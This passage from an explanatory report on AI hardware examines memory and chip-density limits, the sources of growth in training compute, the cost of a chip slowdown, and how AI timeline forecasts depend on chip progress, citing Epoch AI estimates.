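Main memory faces a different obstacle. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to detect. The charge depends on the capacitor's surface area, so a narrower capacitor has to be taller, and the ratio of height to width can't grow forever. DRAM density now doubles only about once a decade. Makers are working on DRAM with several layers of cells in one die, which could let density grow faster. The high-bandwidth memory in today's GPUs stacks finished dies instead, which adds capacity without making each bit cheaper.

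Number formats shorter than four bits could perhaps double performance once or twice more, and tensor cores have already removed most of the overhead that made ordinary units inefficient. New specialised units could still help with particular kinds of model, but a chip designed around today's models may be poorly suited to the next ones.

Memory bandwidth limits how much of any such gain AI companies can use. If the rates since 2007 continue, peak FP16 speed will rise 11-fold in five years, but bandwidth only 2.8-fold. A program would then have to do about four times as many operations on each byte to keep the GPU busy. This is often possible in training, but not when generating text for a few users.

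The most recent data are more encouraging. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory, better connections between GPUs and better software probably account for much of the difference. Growth in peak speed can therefore understate progress in running models, at least for a while.

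### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The number of operations used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than any chip has improved. For models since 2018, Epoch AI attributes this growth to faster chips, more chips and longer training runs.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | ×1.41 | 27% |
| More chips | ×1.69 | 41% |
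| Longer runs | ×1.53 | 33% |
| All three multiplied | ×3.65 | |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the growth factors. Measured directly, training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, which is somewhat more than the product of these factors. The two differ because some figures are missing for some models.

Newer data on costs give a similar split. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, the cost of training 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two rates gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better performance per dollar for about a quarter.

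Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its datacentres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Most of that growth therefore came from added power capacity, with better efficiency contributing a factor of about 1.33 a year.

Longer training runs will probably soon stop contributing to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake a rival's unfinished run. At the current rate, training runs will reach nine months around 2027.

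The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Leading companies can outgrow the market by taking a larger share of it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together already used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even taking all of it would only multiply their compute by three to five.

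### What a slowdown to density growth would cost

Suppose all other improvements in AI chips stopped, so that their speed grew only as fast as logic density in imec's roadmap. Over five years chips would become about 1.54 times as fast. At the rate since 2018 they would become 5.6 times as fast:

loss = 1.41⁵ / 1.54 = 3.6

| Growth in training compute over five years | Chips stay on trend | Chips follow density only |
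|---|---|---|
| Runs keep getting longer | ×640 | ×180 |
| Runs stay the same length | ×77 | ×21 |

Training compute now grows fivefold a year, so a 3.6-fold loss amounts to a delay of about ten months by the end of the five years. If runs stopped getting longer and the number of chips kept growing at the old rate, the delay would be about a year and a half. Ending the growth in run length would itself reduce compute by a factor of 8.4, more than twice the reduction from the slowdown in chips.

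The loss depends on which density trend continues. Density in Nvidia's datacentre GPUs grew by 21% a year from the A100 to Rubin, and if that rate continued, the loss would be only 2.1-fold. If density doubled every ten years, its recent pace in phone chips, the loss would be 3.9-fold.

Performance per dollar would stop improving altogether if wafer prices kept rising as fast as transistor density, as they roughly have with the 2 nm process. Buyers would then lose the 7.3-fold gain that five years of 49% annual growth would have given them. Training compute grows by that much in about 15 months at its current pace. Lower profit margins at Nvidia could give buyers back part of the lost gain, but only once.

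AI companies could make up for slower chips by buying more of them. To offset a 3.6-fold loss, they would have to increase the number of chips in the largest training runs about 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold. If each chip used as much power as before, a training run that would have needed one gigawatt would need 3.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt datacentre takes about two years, so companies would have to plan for the slowdown well before it began.

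### Which AI forecasts depend on better chips

Forecasts for the next two or three years depend mainly on spending. Companies have already ordered much of the hardware, and the chips that will be on sale by then are mostly designed. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is far too fast for better chips to be the main cause.

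That growth can't last long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Five more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to $41 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. Spending growth will have to slow well before then, and better chips will have to provide a larger share of any further growth in compute.

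Forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s are therefore much more sensitive to chip progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the economy, based partly on the falling price of computing. In her draft forecast, she assumed that performance per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that prices would fall by about six orders of magnitude before levelling off, as Epoch AI notes. At that rate, performance per dollar would grow 256-fold over 20 years, compared with less than sixfold if it doubled every eight years. The slower rate would greatly delay the arrival of powerful AI in a forecast that relies on decades of cheaper computing, but would hardly change a forecast in which it arrives before 2030.

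Chip progress also depends on AI spending, because sales of AI chips pay for much of the research into the next generation. If AI spending levelled off, chips might improve more slowly just when AI companies most needed better ones. Sales of phones and other devices would still fund some of that research.

Other forecasts depend more on algorithms. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this method. Both kinds had access to the same chips, although reasoning models use more compute for each answer. Predictions that AI will speed up its own development also depend mostly on algorithms, but new ideas need testing, and large experiments need a lot of compute.

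AI that runs on a phone depends more on better chips than AI that runs in a datacentre. A datacentre operator can respond to slow progress by adding chips and power. A phone maker has only a few watts and about 100 mm² of silicon to work with, so running a more capable model requires denser and more efficient chips, faster memory, or algorithms that need less from the hardware.
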